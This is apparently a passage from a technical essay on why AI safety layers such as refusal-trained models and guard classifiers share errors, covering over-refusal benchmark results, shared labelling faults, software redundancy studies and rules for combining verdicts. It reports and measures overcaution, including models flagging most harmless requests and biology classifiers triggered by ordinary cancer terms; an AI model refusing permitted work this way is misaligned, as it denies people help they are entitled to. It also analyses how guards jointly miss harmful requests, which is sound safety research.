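Hu's *Safety-Flag* (July 2026) provides data that can show whether two systems refuse the same requests, which comparing separate studies cannot do. Hu drew 198–200 items, about half of them harmless, from each of seven benchmarks and asked six general-purpose models and four guards whether to flag each one. The benchmarks were BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat (offensive dialogue), ToxiGen (statements about social groups) and Ethics (everyday moral judgements). The guards' averages exclude Ethics, which falls outside their task.

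| System | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B (general) | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% |

Low false-alarm rates often came with high miss rates. WildGuard did well on both measures, but WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlapped with the benchmark of the same name.

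These rates alone can't show how the guards would work together. If a developer used both WildGuard and Aegis, at least one would flag about 29% of the harmless items if their errors were independent. The actual figure could be from 18.7%, if Aegis flags everything that WildGuard does, to 31.8%, if they never flag the same item. Hu doesn't calculate the overlap but has published every system's verdict on every item, so others can calculate it. WildGuard and Aegis would be a useful first pair to check because some of WildGuard's training prompts came from the first Aegis dataset.

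Layers can refuse many of the same harmless requests without a shared cause. On ToxiGen's harmless statements, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% and Mistral-7B flagged 61%. Both must have flagged at least 55% of the statements, including one about the relief of coming out to one's parents. If their errors were independent, the overlap would still be 57%, because Llama flagged almost every statement.

The way Hu posed the question also affected the results. Replacing the letters with "flag" and "do not flag" cut Llama's false alarms on XSTest from 97% to 33%. All six general-purpose models received the same prompt, so some of their shared errors may come from its format.

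Some of the benchmark labels may also be wrong. Hu had two newer models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On Aegis, the two models agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.91) but less closely with the original labels (0.68 and 0.61). Anyone calculating overlap should therefore relabel the shared false alarms first. The general-purpose models are also small and fairly old, and Hu asked them to moderate content, which is a different task from deciding whether to answer a request.

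### When every system fails the same person

*Picking on the Same Person*, which the first section mentioned, studied systems that repeatedly fail the same people. It measures what it calls outcome homogenization:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × …)

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the systems' separate failure rates, so H is 1 if the failures are independent. Suppose two classifiers each misjudge two of four people. If they misjudge the same two, H is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2. In the earlier example, where two layers refuse the same 5% of requests, H is 0.05 / 0.0025 = 20. The overlap is complete and φ is 1 in both cases, but H differs because the failure rates differ, so H is best for comparing systems with similar failure rates.

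The researchers tested shared training data on three datasets common in research on algorithmic fairness.

| Dataset | People or contracts | What the separate models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Loan quality; whether the loan exceeded 2,000 |
| US Census survey | 3.6 million | Employment; income relative to the poverty line; health insurance |
| Law school records | 21,790 | Passing the bar exam; above-average grades |

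For each dataset, the researchers compared training all the models on the same n people with training each model on a different n people. They used four kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 trials.

Training the systems on data from the same people generally raised H, especially when the training sets were small, although in some cases separate data gave a similar or higher value. Failure rates were nearly identical with shared and separate data, so the difference would not have shown up in ordinary accuracy scores. In the census data, H was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. Comparing group averages can therefore miss people whom every system fails. The paper plots H but doesn't tabulate it, and the size of the effect varied between datasets, so no single number summarises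 it.

Shared labels could have a larger effect on safety layers than these fairness experiments indicate. Even the models trained on separate data used labels produced by the same process, so the comparison can't measure the effect of a shared labelling rule. The models also predicted different things about each person, whereas safety layers make similar judgements about the same request. The experiment proposed in the previous section could test for this larger effect.

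#### The reply

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether such sharing excludes more people. Their main example is hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out either way. Even when the employers share an algorithm, the first employer's second choice can still get the other job.

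They also doubt that a shared algorithm would reject the same people every year, since a good one would consider new qualifications and recent work. They argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

The first argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs when the algorithms differed. Refusals resemble hiring by a fixed score, because declining one person's question does not make an answer available to someone else. A layer that reacts to a word is also likely to keep giving the same verdict until somebody retrains it.

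But the comparison with hiring doesn't hold within a single product, because a candidate needs only one employer to make an offer, while a request has to pass every layer. Employers making different errors therefore helps the candidate, but layers making different errors increases the number of refused requests. Hiring is a better comparison for people who can try another company's chatbot. If two chatbots each refuse 5% of harmless requests, someone who tries both gets no answer 0.25% of the time if the refusals are independent, and 5% if both refuse the same requests.

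Hedden and Raghavan's point about detection does carry over. Correcting one shared rule can repair several layers at once, provided that somebody finds it.

### Tracing refusals to a shared rule

Benchmarks contain only the harmless requests their creators thought of, so a developer should start with refusals from real use.

1. Draw a random sample of refused requests and remove personal details. Replay each request through every layer separately, because a request that one layer blocks may never reach the next.
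2. Mix in some answered requests and have people label them all without seeing the outcome. Choose the reviewers as for a label audit, and have at least some work without the original guidelines.
3. Pick out the harmless requests that two or more layers refuse.
4. Group these by word, group name or topic, then change one detail at a time. If both layers pass a question once "overdose" becomes "too much", the word is a likely cause.
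5. Use the lineage register to find similar items in each layer's training data. Check how often they have a harmful label, and which annotator, model or rule supplied it.
6. Correct the labels or the rule and retrain every affected layer. Test the result on new harmless and harmful prompts about the same topic, in case the correction has caused misses.

The first step needs a reliable way to recognise refusals. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes little compute but can overcount or undercount them. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from model judges, and gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges.

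In an invented example, reviewers find 400 harmless requests among a developer's refusals. The model alone refuses 160 of them, the guard alone refuses 90, and both refuse 150. Of those 150, 96 mention an overdose, and the reviewers use the register to trace these refusals to one rule in the labelling guidelines. Removing the guard would allow answers to the 90 requests that it alone refuses, but the model would still refuse all 96 overdose requests. Correcting the rule and retraining both layers could allow answers to those 96 while keeping both safeguards.

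The developer can't calculate φ from the refused requests alone, because they leave out the requests that both layers passed. The model refuses 310 of the 400, the guard refuses 240, and both refuse 150. If the 400 came from 10,000 harmless requests, both layers passed the other 9,600, and independent errors would produce only about seven joint refusals. The layers therefore overlap far more than chance would predict. Using only the 400 would raise the expected number to 186 and make the layers appear to overlap less than chance would predict.

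Some shared refusals will turn out to be deliberate. Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer might refuse to help stage a massacre for a television show, because otherwise anyone could get harmful instructions by claiming to write fiction. The label then reflects a policy choice, and the developer should count refusing scriptwriters as a drawback of that policy.

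## Building separate data for separate layers

A developer can quickly correct a shared rule once somebody finds it, but a test built from the same data as the layers won't reveal it. The remedy is to give the test, and sometimes each layer, its own data.

### What a developer can separate

The table lists seven options, roughly from least to most work. Writing a few hundred new test prompts takes little work. A second taxonomy needs its own guidelines and labels, and somebody has to map its categories to the old ones.

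| What to separate | Shared error it removes | Shared error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Good scores on memorised prompts or close copies | Wrong labels and missing topics |
| Test labels | The training team's mistakes in the answer key | Topics missing from the prompts |
| Prompt sources | Harms that one group of writers never thought of | Mistakes by a shared labelling team |
| Labelling teams | One team lead's interpretation of unclear cases | The vendor's training materials and quality checks |
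| Vendors | One company's habits and training | Wrong rules in the guidelines |
| Guideline authors | Wrong rules and misleading examples | Categories missing from the taxonomy |
| Taxonomies | Missing categories and narrow definitions | Harms that neither list includes |

A developer that pays for an expensive option doesn't automatically get the benefits of the cheaper ones. If it hires a second vendor but gives it the first vendor's guidelines, both vendors will apply any wrong rules in them. If an old collection of prompts has no stalking requests, a new taxonomy won't add any. The developer should therefore choose based on what earlier checks found. A coverage check that finds empty categories points to new prompts or a new taxonomy, while an audit that finds the same mistake on every item of one kind points to new guidelines or a new team.

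None of the seven options removes weaknesses that layers inherit from a common base model, or makes a difficult request easy to judge.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tried separate development long before language models existed. Some critical systems, including flight controls on Airbus aircraft, run two or more programs that different teams wrote for the same task. If one program fails, another may still give the right answer. Early calculations of the benefit often assumed that such programs would fail independently.

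In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other.

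Every program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used different cases for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on one million inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

The programs were very reliable individually, failing on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

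About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not the specification. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent such faults, since all the common faults in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

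Separate development still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that voting groups of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular system.

#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise with too little testing and no documented rules for keeping the programmers apart, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also claimed that their own experiments had produced different results.

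Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their work. They had published their isolation rules, which they said were the same as UCLA's. Their programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. UCLA's latest study counted identical faults, but Knight and Leveson found no sign that it tested whether failures were independent.

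That difference matters because programs can fail on the same input through different faults. Some of the joint failures in the 1986 experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs, so counting only identical faults would miss them.

The reply gives only one side's account, but it also cites outside evidence from a NASA-led group, which collected the same kind of data from 20 other programs and again found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to that group.

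Some of the criticism was fair. The programs were short, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and did not claim that the method never works. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence without measuring it, but much weaker evidence about how large the overlap will be elsewhere.

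### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offer an explanation that needs no contact between the teams. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if we pick the program at random from all those that programmers might have written. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

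joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is implausible for real tasks. When difficulty varies, separately written programs fail together more often than that rate.

That result assumes both teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, allow each team a different method, and therefore its own θ:

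joint failure rate = (average of θ₁)(average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other. The programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same arithmetic applies to labelling teams. In an invented example, a team of clinicians and a team of community moderators each label 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly mark 100 of them safe. The clinicians do well on medical requests but often misunderstand slang, while the moderators understand slang but often misjudge medical requests.

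| Requests | Clinicians' mistakes | Moderators' mistakes | Expected joint mistakes: two clinical teams | Expected joint mistakes: clinicians and moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 medical | 5 | 75 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 in slang | 75 | 5 | 56.25 | 3.75 |
| **All 1,000** | **100** | **100** | **57** | **8** |

If two teams' errors were independent, they would be expected to make 10 joint mistakes. Two clinical teams who never meet make 57, while a team of clinicians and a team of moderators make eight. All the teams have the same error rate, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would see no reason to prefer one pairing to the other.

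The teams need to differ in ways that affect which items they find hard. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults in separately written programs and concluded that minor differences in the working environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. Hiring a second clinical team in another city would probably do equally little. Before signing a contract, a developer can have both teams label the same few hundred borderline items and compare their mistakes by topic to see whether they find different items hard.

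### What carries over to datasets

Here too, the main lesson is that developers have to measure independence and can't infer it from an organisation chart. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results also suggest this, since their safeguards mostly shared no training data but still often failed on the same requests.

Labelling projects often screen annotators with items that already have an answer key. If two teams are screened with the same items, both will be made up of people who agree with the same key, including its mistakes. Each team should therefore have its own screening items, preferably with answers from different experts, just as each program in the 1986 experiment had its own acceptance test.

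Complete isolation is not always best, though. *When Does "Diversity" in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the earlier models to teams that share some influences, such as corrections to the specification or a common set of test cases. A shared correction can make every program more reliable, but it can also spread one view of the problem to all the teams. Whether the system improves depends on which effect is larger. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication that helps engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

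As a compromise, Knight and Leveson answered students' questions individually by email and told everyone only when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification. A labelling project can likewise correct errors in the policy for both teams but keep each team's question-and-answer sheet from the other.

Three differences limit the comparison with software. The first is that a program's output was right or wrong, whereas a safety label partly reflects a choice of policy. If the test team follows a stricter policy than the training team, the test will count some answers as misses that the developer considers correct. Someone has to separate these from real errors, as in a label audit.

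Training also affects which errors a layer makes. A model can learn the correct pattern despite scattered mistakes in its labels, and it can make mistakes that are not in its labels. Two datasets with different errors may therefore still produce layers whose errors overlap.

Finally, the software experiments used random inputs, but someone seeking harmful help will search for requests that get past every layer. Even a small set of such requests can therefore matter more than its share of ordinary traffic suggests.

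### Training models to make different errors

A developer that can't afford new data might hope to use its existing data to train models that make different errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines when this is possible. It considers several models that each make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and analyzes how often all of them are wrong about the same case. Its results are mathematical proofs, not measurements of trained models.

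Suppose a model trained on a random dataset has probability q of being wrong about a particular case. If k models are each trained on an independent dataset, the chance that all are wrong is qᵏ. With q at 10% and three models, that is 0.1%.

The cheaper option is to train k models on one dataset and change only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. This helps if errors depend mostly on the seed. The paper proves a limit for training methods that are "replicable", meaning that with a fixed seed they usually make the same prediction even when the dataset is redrawn from the same source. If ρ is the chance that the prediction changes, and q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets:

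chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 10%, ρ at 1% and three models, the limit is 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. This is well below the 10% for one model but far above the 0.1% from independent data. Replicable training also needs so much data that, according to the paper, separate datasets are more efficient unless a developer wants replicability for another reason.

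Retraining with new random seeds doesn't help when the error comes from the dataset. If stalking requests make up 0.1% of a source, a random sample of 3,000 items has a 5% chance of containing none, and every model trained on that sample may then fail on such requests. Doubling the sample lowers the chance to about 0.25%. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

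It also covers the case of a developer with a fixed amount of data, citing an earlier result that training two models on separate halves can give a better guarantee against joint errors than training one model on everything and using it twice. Each model is weaker on its own, but their mistakes overlap less. The proof gives only the rate at which errors shrink as data grows, so a developer can't use it to work out how much a particular guard would gain.

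That last result assumes that the labels are correct and that a model of the chosen type could fit them perfectly. This is a serious limitation for safety data, because if annotators made the same mistake throughout the dataset, both halves contain it. Splitting the data helps with items that are missing by chance, but correcting a wrong labeling rule requires new labels.

Older research on combining classifiers offers other methods. Alotaibi and Ahmed mention resampling the data, changing how a model represents its inputs, using different types of model, and penalising models during training when they agree. They also cite a finding that diversity measures only imperfectly predict how well a combination performs. Penalising agreement is risky for safety layers, because two layers should agree on requests that both judge correctly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* leaves penalties that target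 only shared errors to future work.

### Dividing a budget of 20,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 20,000 labels for a refusal-training set, a guard and a test. The test needs 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Briefing an extra team and collecting prompts for it costs as much as another 2,000 labels. The developer is considering three plans:

- **One pool:** one team labels everything, and both layers train on the same 18,000 items.
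- **Separate test:** a second team labels test prompts from its own source, and both layers train on the remaining 16,000 items.
- **Separate everything:** the refusal model, the guard and the test each have their own source and team.

As in the first section's example, 50 of every 1,000 harmful requests concern stalking. The original team labels all 50 safe, while the other teams label them correctly. On the remaining 950 requests, the layers' errors are independent, and each layer misses 5% after training on 18,000 items. The miss rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training items, so training on a quarter as many would double it.

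| | One pool | Separate test | Separate everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels for each layer | 18,000 | 16,000 | 7,000 |
| Each layer's miss rate on the other 950 requests | 5.0% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Actual joint misses per 1,000 harmful requests | 52 | 53 | 10 |
| Joint misses that the test reveals | 2 | 53 | 10 |
| Joint misses after correcting the errors revealed | 52 | 3 | 6 |

The separate test costs 2,000 training labels, or 11% of the training data, and adds less than one joint miss per 1,000 requests. In return, it reveals the 50 stalking requests that the one-pool test counts as harmless. After the developer corrects the rule and retrains both layers, only about three joint misses remain. (The table leaves out the cost of relabelling.)

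Separating everything gives better protection at first, because the guard has learned to catch most stalking requests. But each layer loses 61% of its training data, so after the correction this plan leaves about twice as many joint misses as separating the test alone. Separating everything is a better choice if the test is likely to miss errors. If the test team had also marked stalking safe, the developer would have stayed at 53 joint misses with only a separate test, compared with 10 if everything were separate.

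These results depend on the invented numbers, particularly on how quickly the layers get worse with less data. A developer can estimate this by training each layer on half of an existing dataset and comparing the miss rates.

A cheaper option is for the developer to keep one pool and pay a second team to relabel 500 of the 2,000 test prompts, chosen at random. About 12 of them would concern stalking, which is probably enough for somebody to notice the pattern. Relabeling would not reveal a topic missing from the pool.

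### How separation fails

Datasets that are nominally separate can still share a source of errors. For example, two vendors may use the same subcontractor, as described in the section on tracing.

Teams may also copy guidelines. A new vendor might ask for an example of good instructions and receive the old ones, or a manager who moves between projects might bring a familiar question-and-answer sheet. Comparing the documents can reveal this, especially if both contain the same unusual examples. It is safer to give the new author only the policy's purpose and scope and have them write the rules from scratch. The developer should then ask about any differences between the two sets of rules before removing them.

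Teams with different guidelines can still make the same errors if they rely on the same language model. Both vendors might use it to suggest labels, or annotators might consult it without permission. To check for this, the developer can collect 100 items that experts agree the model mislabels and mix them into each team's work. A supervised group of annotators without access to the model should label the same items, since some may be hard enough that people make the same mistake on their own. If the supervised group makes the model's mistake on 15 items and a vendor's team makes it on 70, the team is probably relying on the model.

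Separation can also break down after the data is labeled. Suppose the test team marks stalking requests harmful, and the developer sends the disagreements to the training team for a final decision. The training team will probably restore its own labels, and the test labels will again match the ones used to train the layers. Someone outside both teams should settle disputes.

### What a reviewer should ask for

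A claim that a test is "independent" is hard to assess without details. Five kinds of evidence would support it:

1. **The lineage register.** The developer should hand over the whole register, including any fields marked "undisclosed".
2. **Contracts or team lists.** These should name subcontractors, team leads, guideline authors and any models used for labelling.
3. **Overlap results.** The developer should report exact matches, shared seed prompts and the closest pairs between the test and each training set, and let the reviewer read a sample of those pairs.
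4. **Joint-miss results.** The reviewer needs each layer's result on every item, with labels from a separate team, and not only an overall φ.
5. **Control of the test.** A change log should show who can edit the prompts, labels and scoring rules, and the date and reason for every change.

If engineers who train the guard can delete test items as "mislabelled" after seeing the results, they may delete the ones that expose the guard's errors. They should be able to challenge an item, but somebody else should decide whether to remove it. The reviewer can also ask for the score with and without the removed items.

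Existing rules cover parts of this list. The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document the sources of their training and testing data and give regulators that documentation on request. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, developers of the most capable models who sign the safety chapter commit to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Those evaluators can still use public prompts that the layers trained on, or a grading model that learned from the same labels. A reviewer would therefore still need the evidence above.

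According to Littlewood and colleagues, civil aviation guidelines at the time of their review did not require separately written software. A company could cite such software in place of some other safety practices, but had to demonstrate the specific benefit it claimed. If an AI developer cites a second guard as a reason to release a model, reviewers could likewise require the developer to show how many of the first guard's misses the second one catches.

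## Deciding where layers should agree and where they should differ

A developer that gives each layer its own guidelines, labels and team will probably reduce shared errors, but it may also have several definitions of harm. For example, the model might help a novelist write a burglary scene, but a guard with a stricter rule on crime might block the answer. The developer has to decide which differences between layers are worth having, because some only result in inconsistent treatment of users.

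### The case for one policy

A single written policy makes refusals predictable, because users can learn what the product won't do. When someone appeals, the reviewer can check the refusal against one rule. Two people who ask for the same thing get the same treatment, whichever layer judges their request. If a law bans some type of content, the developer can check one document against it. A policy change can take effect in every layer at once.

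That last benefit comes slowly with ordinary guards, because a new rule requires new labels and retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that take a written policy as input when they classify content and give a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal version, Safety Reasoner, that lets the company update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI also uses its written policies in refusal training, as an earlier section described, so the same policy can shape both the model's refusals and the guard's verdicts.

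OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the hardest, each model classified content under several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy.

| Model | Every policy right | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
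| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no guard training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column looks worse than it is. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten right only 46.3% of the time.

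OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. Its written reasoning can also include invented material that doesn't match the policy, so a person deciding an appeal shouldn't rely on that reasoning.

Models also struggle with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found the exact set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were separate, 2.0% when the policy added exceptions and conditions, and 0.2% when it also used invented terminology. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. This measure is strict, because each conversation broke about six rules and a guard that found only five would still block it.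 When gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised, its score on policies with exceptions and conditions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, so much of the difficulty lies in combining rules.

Policy length can also make layers differ. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests policies of 400–600 tokens (words or parts of words) and warns that each added policy somewhat reduces accuracy. Real policies are much longer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) puts the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky at about 3,000 words and Meta's at 26,000. A developer would have to shorten or split such a policy for the guard, and could drop an exception that the other layers still follow.

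Some guards can't follow a new policy. On random Bluesky posts, a Llama Guard model had an F1 score of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the model it was built from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap.

### Combining three verdicts

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and falsely refuse 1% of harmless ones. The results depend on whether their errors are independent and on how many layers must flag a request to block it. In the last row, a person decides whenever the layers disagree and is right 95% of the time.

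| Rule | Independent: misses | Independent: false refusals | Identical: misses | Identical: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on any flag | 0.1% | 2.97% | 10% | 1% |
| Block on two flags | 2.8% | 0.03% | 10% | 1% |
| Send disagreements to a person | 1.45% | 0.15% | 10% | 1% |

If any layer can block a request, making the layers independent cuts misses to a hundredth of one layer's rate but nearly triples false refusals, because the layers' separate mistakes add up. Requiring two layers to flag a request before it is blocked produces fewer misses and fewer false refusals than a single layer. This rule is harder to apply to the model's own refusals. If the model declines a request that both guards pass, there is still no answer to show, so the product would have to ask again or use another model.

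Sending disagreements to a person also works well in theory, but users would have to wait for an answer, and there could be too many disagreements to review. If a product gets a million requests a day and 1% are harmful, reviewers would receive about 32,000 disagreements daily, more than 90% of them about harmless requests. Human review is more practical for appeals, or for checking a sample of disagreements afterwards.

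None of the three rules helps with errors that all the layers share. In the first section's example, every layer passes the same 50 stalking requests in 1,000 and independently misses 5% of the rest. Blocking on any flag leaves a miss rate of 5.0%, and the other two rules leave 5.7%. The person never sees the stalking requests, because the layers agree on them.

With independent errors, the choice between one flag and two depends on costs. Blocking on any flag prevents 2.7 more misses per 100 harmful requests and causes 2.94 more false refusals per 100 harmless ones. If there are h harmless requests for every harmful one, it is worthwhile when:

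cost of a miss / cost of a false refusal > (2.94 / 2.7) × h ≈ 1.09h

### Sharing the policy and separating the labels

A developer can try to get both benefits by giving every layer the same policy but separate examples, separate labels, and separate people or models to apply the policy to cases.

A developer could use different interpreters in different layers. Majumdar and colleagues guided models with either Bluesky's written policy or past moderation decisions. The best F1 scores on random posts were 0.60 and 0.59, so one layer could work from rules and another from precedents with little loss of accuracy. However, using precedents made open models more than six times slower. The developer could also use a guard from a different company. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes an NVIDIA guard that accepts a custom policy. On one set of safety policies, it reached an F1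 score of 0.91, the same as IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. The developer would still have to compare the two interpreters' verdicts item by item.

A model that reads the policy has also learned from labels. For example, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. Two such models that learned from the same experts could misread a new rule in the same way.

In this invented example, three layers screen 1,000 harmful requests, and a request is blocked if any layer flags it. The policy forbids helping stalkers, but one labelling team wrongly marks such requests as safe. The policy doesn't cover discrimination. Each layer independently misses 5% of the remaining requests.

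| Harmful requests | Number | Get through: one set of labels | Get through: shared policy, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking (one team mislabels it) | 50 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Discrimination (no rule) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Other | 920 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **80** | **30** |

Separate labels almost eliminate the stalking misses, because two of the three layers learned from teams that applied the rule correctly. Separate labels don't help with the discrimination misses, which come from a missing rule. A wrong rule would have the same effect, because every careful team would apply it.

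A test written under the same policy would have the same gap, so it would show a miss rate of about 0.02% when the true rate is 3%. Part of the test therefore has to come from outside the policy. For example, the developer could take a fifth of the items from real incidents and other organisations' hazard lists, and have people judge the answers without reading the policy.

The developer should report the two parts separately, because a failure on the inside part means a layer broke the rules, while a failure on the outside part may mean the rules need changing.

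An outside test matters more when many developers adopt the same policy text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced prewritten policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard. The first release covers six topics, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges, but not bullying. Every developer that adopts the set without adding to it will have the same gap.

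### What a disagreement reveals

When two layers with the same policy disagree about the same content, either one of them has made a mistake or the policy supports both readings.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied the second possibility in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated requests that set two values against each other, gave them to five OpenAI models, and had three judge models check the answers against OpenAI's published specification for model behavior. All five models broke the specification in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most and 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. Some of these cases exposed contradictions in the specification. For example, refusing a risky research question broke the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it broke a safety rule.

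The judges also disagreed often (κ = 0.42). One accepted an explanation of how banks assess loans because it was educational, while another objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. The 9.7% figure includes only answers that at least two judges objected to. If one objection is enough to count as a violation, the figure rises to 49.4%, so the rule for combining verdicts matters in tests too.

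Unclear rules may be common. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five models applied 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. Many of these rules were broad principles, such as showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", so models might disagree less when applying a detailed moderation policy.

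To tell an error from an unclear rule, a developer can give a sample of disagreements to two reviewers who have the policy but can't see the layers' verdicts. Each reviewer decides the case and names the rule that settles it. Majumdar and colleagues found that two models mostly cited the same rules when they agreed but not when they disagreed, which suggests that naming the rule is informative. In some disputes, one model applied the definition of a rude post and the other an exception.

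- **The reviewers agree and name the same rule.** The layer that differs has probably made an error. The developer should correct the label, look for similar items in that layer's data and retrain it, leaving the policy alone.
- **The reviewers disagree or name different rules.** The rule is unclear. Its owners should choose a reading and state which rule takes precedence, and the developer then relabels the affected items for every layer. Until that is done, every layer should follow one temporary reading so that users get the same treatment.

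He et al. tested two remedies for unclear rules: rewriting the rule until different readings led to the same verdict, and telling every model how to interpret it, for instance literally or according to its purpose. Both made verdicts more consistent, but neither makes a rule correct. If every layer applies a rule literally, they may all miss a harm that the wording doesn't mention. The developer should therefore check a rewritten rule against cases that people have already decided without using it.

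Reviewers should also see some cases where all the layers agree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that the specification allowed it. A search for disagreements would have missed that case.

### Severe, rare harms

Any layer should be able to block requests for severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon. If one request in 10,000 seeks such help, then by the formula above, blocking on any flag is better when a miss does more harm than about 11,000 false refusals. That is easy to accept for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The layers should share a policy on what is forbidden, but separate labels and interpreters are also most worthwhile for these harms.

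False refusals still matter here. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with broad biology classifiers, which pass flagged requests to a less capable model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that the company accepted tight restrictions because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Anthropic had said its safeguards would redirect fewer than 5% of sessions, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, but an immunologist complained that ordinary cancer terminology triggered them.

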